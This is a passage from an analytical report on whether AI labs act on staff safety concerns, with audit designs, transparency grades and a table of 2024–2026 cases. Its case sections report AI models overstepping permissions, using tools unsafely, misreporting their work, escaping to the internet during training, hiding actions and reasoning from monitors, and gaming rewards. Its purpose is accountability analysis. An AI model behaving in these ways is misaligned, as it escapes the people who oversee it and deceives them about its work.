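Suppose the experts find that 12 of the 40 concerns were sound, and that the lab changed its plans for nine of those (75%) and for four of the other 28 (14%). That difference is large and encouraging, but with only 12 sound concerns, the lab's long-run rate for sound concerns could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. An audit of this size is enough to distinguish a good pathway from a nominal one, but probably not from a mediocre one.

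Test concerns are useful because the assessor knows the right answer in advance. It also takes few of them to find faults in a channel. If the channel loses one report in five, ten tests have an 89% chance of exposing at least one loss. However, no lab will delay a real release over an invented problem, so the assessor has to reveal the test before a decision takes effect. Tests can therefore show whether examiners find a flaw, but not whether executives would give anything up because of it.

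Test concerns would also take up examiners' time while real problems waited, and an examiner might dismiss a real warning as a test. Both risks would be smaller if the assessor submitted only a few tests a year and everyone treated each concern as real until the assessor revealed that it wasn't.

A full audit takes months and shows outsiders a lab's internal arguments, which its lawyers will dislike. A smaller audit would still be worth doing. An auditor could ask the testing teams what they objected to in the last three releases and check whether anything in the plans changed. Even the engineer could ask a few trusted colleagues whether the last serious concern each of them raised changed a decision. If none of them can name one that did, she has learned more than she could from reading the policy, although three or four people could all have been unlucky even if the process works.

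### "Level 2" transparency

AIWI grades labs by how much they publish about their whistleblowing systems. A lab reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy. Level 2 requires it to regularly publish how many reports it received and resolved, what it improved and how well the system works. AIWI suggests that labs track how many reporters stay anonymous, how many suffer retaliation and how satisfied reporters are with the process.

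No lab had reached Level 2 in December 2025, and none appears to have done so since. Anthropic had come closest. It was the first frontier lab to publicly promise to monitor its own reporting system, including through external reviews, and AIWI counted Anthropic's answer to METR as an informal disclosure about how staff used the system. But AIWI had no details of what the company would measure, and telling one evaluator about one kind of report falls far short of publishing regular figures.

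Level 2 would be a real improvement. The share of anonymous reports is a better indicator than it sounds. Among the companies ASIC surveyed, those with the fewest anonymous reports tended to have more reports overall, as you would expect if people who trust a system are more willing to use it and to sign their names. That comparison covers only 43 companies, though. A lab also shouldn't try to lower the share directly, since the easiest way is to discourage anonymous reports.

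Most of these figures would still measure the process rather than its results. If a lab announced that it had resolved all 14 safety concerns it received, readers wouldn't know whether it had fixed the problems or closed the files. The lab would inform readers much better by publishing how many concerns led it to change a plan, along with a few anonymised cases that show the plan before and after.

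Labs have two reasonable objections to this. First, even an anonymised case could identify someone on a small team. To reduce that risk, a lab could combine several years of cases, or let an outside assessor read the full files and publish only a conclusion. Second, the first lab to publish will probably look worse than rivals that publish nothing, because journalists can easily write a headline about 60 safety concerns. Labs could avoid most of this second problem by agreeing to publish the same figures on the same day.

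## What the public record shows about the labs

Most of what outsiders know about labs' responses to staff concerns comes from leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own announcements. The table lists the better-documented cases from 2024 to 2026, including two where it isn't clear that staff raised a concern.

| Problem | Who raised it | Response | Did the decision change? | How long it took | Cost to the lab |
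|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its instructions | Researchers, through safety tests | Withheld the model | Yes | Before the planned October release | Nearly two months' delay |
| OpenAI: a model in training gets online | An automated monitor | Paused training of its top models | Yes | About 2.5 hours to stop the run | 11 days of training |
| OpenAI: poor monitoring of tests | Two employees | Kept to the schedule | Only after the Hugging Face break-in | Months | Nothing until the break-in |
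| OpenAI: too little time to test GPT-4o | Safety staff | Launched the model | No | – | Nothing |
| Anthropic: security for a new model | Unknown | Delayed pre-training | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic: whether misalignment risk is still "very low" | Senior staff, who disagreed | Raised the rating to "low" | Yes | Unknown | Some bad publicity |
| Google DeepMind: military contracts | About 200 employees | Kept the contracts | No | – | Nothing |
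| Meta: chatbot companions for minors | Safety staff | Gave minors access | Not for about two years | About two years | Nothing at first |
| xAI: alleged neglect of safety | An engineer | Dismissed him, he says | No sign that it did | – | A lawsuit |

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns "voiced by its researchers". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reported that in the company's safety tests the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult work,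 and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

This is the best public example of a lab changing course. OpenAI gave up a product and its release date on the day Anthropic launched a rival model, Sonnet 5.5. But none of these accounts mentions an executive who wanted to release the model anyway. If the safety team ran its usual tests and the leaders accepted the result, nobody had to be persuaded. So the case is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that the engineer could stop one by arguing that the tests are bad.

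OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue agents for that week, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Earlier in September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Sam Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Postponing a launch may therefore have cost it less than usual.

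One way to separate these causes is to compare GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only weeks earlier. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI released Astra but withheld GPT-6.1, probably because GPT-6.1 was worse and the company had become more cautious. Asianet Newsable reported that GPT-6.1 had regressed on key safety measures, which explains why OpenAI stopped this particular model. The incidents and the political pressure may explain why failing the tests was enough to stop it.

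### The training pause and the release of GPT-6.2

OpenAI's training pause that September had a different cause. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline got onto the internet during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about 2.5 more hours, according to Mint. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts applied, the run should have stopped about two hours sooner.

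The incident prompted the response in this case. OpenAI had likewise attributed its August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and test results, without mentioning the two employees who had asked for better monitoring.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. It had already cut many of the connections that models might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially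 exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

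Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

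That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. These results compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the scrapped GPT-6.1, so it could still be a great improvement on that model. But GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. thezvi argued that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The researchers' concerns led to at least a delay and another round of training, but it isn't clear how much of the original problem OpenAI fixed.

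### Anthropic's delay and its revised risk rating

In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work. (Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The claim takes up part of one sentence in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article about staff fears. The company's spokesperson apparently didn't name the model or explain how long the delay lasted, who asked for it or what it cost. The description would fit either a two-day wait for a contractor or a two-month delay that researchers forced on reluctant executives.

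Incidents may well have contributed. Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into outside systems during tests, and the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the security work that followed. Anthropic extended monitoring to most of its internal use of agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and the company noticed only when it reviewed old records after an accident at OpenAI. If any Anthropic staff had spotted the problem earlier, their warning didn't get far enough to prompt a review.

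Internal disagreement over Anthropic's risk rating is better documented. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but wanted to reflect its uncertainty. According to The Next Web, the Claude model that reviewed the draft reported that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

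So at least some senior staff argued for the more worrying rating and got it. That is encouraging, because a company about to list its shares has an obvious reason to prefer "very low". But recent incidents had strengthened their case, and the new rating didn't require Anthropic to withdraw a model, so this is less impressive than winning an argument that delayed something.

### How Anthropic's biological weapons filters stayed off

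The same Risk Report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, mostly to help train and test models, and they exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review.

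Anthropic later had another Claude model search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that real harm was very unlikely. But it said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

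It isn't publicly clear how Anthropic found the gap. In April 2026 an outside tip led it to a different failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reported the two failures as separate and didn't mention any employee who had warned about the filters.

Nobody seems to have noticed the gap for 11 months, so it fits a failure at the first stage of the pathway better, and it isn't evidence that Anthropic ignored its staff. Some people must have seen the models answer questions that the filters should have blocked. The professional attackers may have assumed that someone had turned the filters off for them, and a contractor paid to rate answers might not have known the filters existed. Anthropic could have learned of the problem sooner if it had told these people what should happen when they asked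 about biological weapons, and whom to contact if something else happened.

Anthropic contained the problem with the contractors' key within 90 minutes of learning about it. This suggests that the company can act quickly on a clear security failure, at least when the fix doesn't delay a product.

### Cases where the lab kept to its plan

The rushed testing of GPT-4o is the best-known case of safety staff having too little time. The complaint became public two months after the May 2024 launch, when staff spoke anonymously to the Washington Post, and it isn't clear whether any of them had formally asked for a delay. If nobody had, the case shows a rushed schedule and perhaps a reluctance to object, but not that OpenAI rejected a concern.

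The publicity doesn't seem to have given later testers more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the difference to more efficient methods, including automated tests. That could be true, since a machine can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, but automation helps less with the engineer's kind of doubt, because someone still has to work out whether the tests measure the right thing.

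The case of the two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in is clearer, because executives answered them and kept to the schedule. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team most of the computing power it had promised, and Leopold Aschenbrenner lost his job after sending directors a memo about security.

OpenAI could be just as defensive with outsiders. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told it about a way to break into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to Frenkel and colleagues. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Hacktron could demonstrate a working attack, but an employee worried about a test usually has no such proof.

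About 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. In August, TIME reported that leaders had given them no meaningful response. Their objection was closer to ethics than to technical safety. Google staff had changed a major company decision in 2018, but through public protest. Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract called Project Maven after thousands of employees signed a petition and some resigned.

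In 2024, safety staff at Meta objected to chatbot companions that could have romantic or sexual conversations with minors, according to internal documents from a New Mexico lawsuit that Reuters reported on in January 2026. Meta gave minors access anyway. It accused the state of cherry-picking documents. That January, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. It was facing a trial and intense criticism by then, so outside pressure probably influenced that decision more than the original warnings did.

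Devin Kim's lawsuit over his dismissal is the main public case at xAI, and no court has tested his claims. thezvi recalled Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. If xAI had no such department, an employee with a concern would struggle to find anyone whose job was to examine it.

### What staff told Axios about unreleased models

Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. They described models that cheated to earn rewards in training and hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Several employees thought executives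 had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that leaders would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic is right about internal models, since internal models broke into Hugging Face. But this also undermines the compromise, favoured by some people at the labs, of keeping the best models inside the company. In these responses, neither company said what happened to any particular employee's concern.

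An article with this many sources is strong evidence that the worry exists at both companies and isn't confined to a few people. It also fits what people have said under their own names. When he left Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wrote that some of his colleagues thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, according to the Associated Press (2026).

The article can't show how common the worry is. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, so 25 people would be less than 0.5% of its staff, and some of the sources may have worked at neither company. Alarmed people also have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones do. The article doesn't establish whether the worried employees used an internal channel or whether anyone examined their concerns. Many of them might still have been worried enough to talk to a reporter even if executives had heard them out, rerun the tests and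 held the models back.

### What the outside ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on many aspects of safety. In its winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The institute scored whistleblowing policies separately, using policy documents and companies' survey answers, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received almost the same score.

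SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies manage risk. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. A culture of speaking up is one of many criteria, so readers can learn very little about it from the overall percentage. SaferAI also works mainly from what companies publish, so it underrates labs that keep good practices private.

Both ratings help identify what a lab hasn't promised, but neither involves tracing a sample of concerns through to a decision, as an audit would. The institute also considers companies' public record on whistleblowing, which has its own problems.

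### Which cases become public

An employee has a reason to talk to a journalist if her warning was ignored, but probably not if her manager reran the tests and postponed the release. The second case would also make a less interesting story. Companies publicise some of their corrections, which they select themselves.

These habits can distort the record badly. Suppose staff at a lab raise 100 sound concerns, and the lab acts on 80 and ignores 20. If one in ten of the ignored concerns becomes public but only one in 100 of the corrections does, outsiders will hear of two failures and, on average, 0.8 successes. About 71% of the public cases will be failures, although the lab ignored only 20% of the concerns. If the company then announces four more of its corrections to make itself look good, the share falls to 29%, even though its treatment of staff hasn't changed.

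OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 could be one of those flattering corrections. It came a day before the White House meeting, with an executive available to explain it, and the company stood to benefit that week from being seen to stop. The decision may still have been sincere, but OpenAI had less reason to publicise a case where it overruled its researchers. Anthropic's account of its filters deserves more trust in this respect because it made the company look careless.

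The chance that a case becomes public also varies between labs. OpenAI accounts for so much of the table partly because many of its former employees are willing to criticise it and journalists follow it closely. If another lab ignored just as many sound concerns but its staff were half as likely to talk, perhaps because they were more afraid, it would have half as many public scandals. The short list of cases at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is therefore only weak evidence that they handle concerns better.
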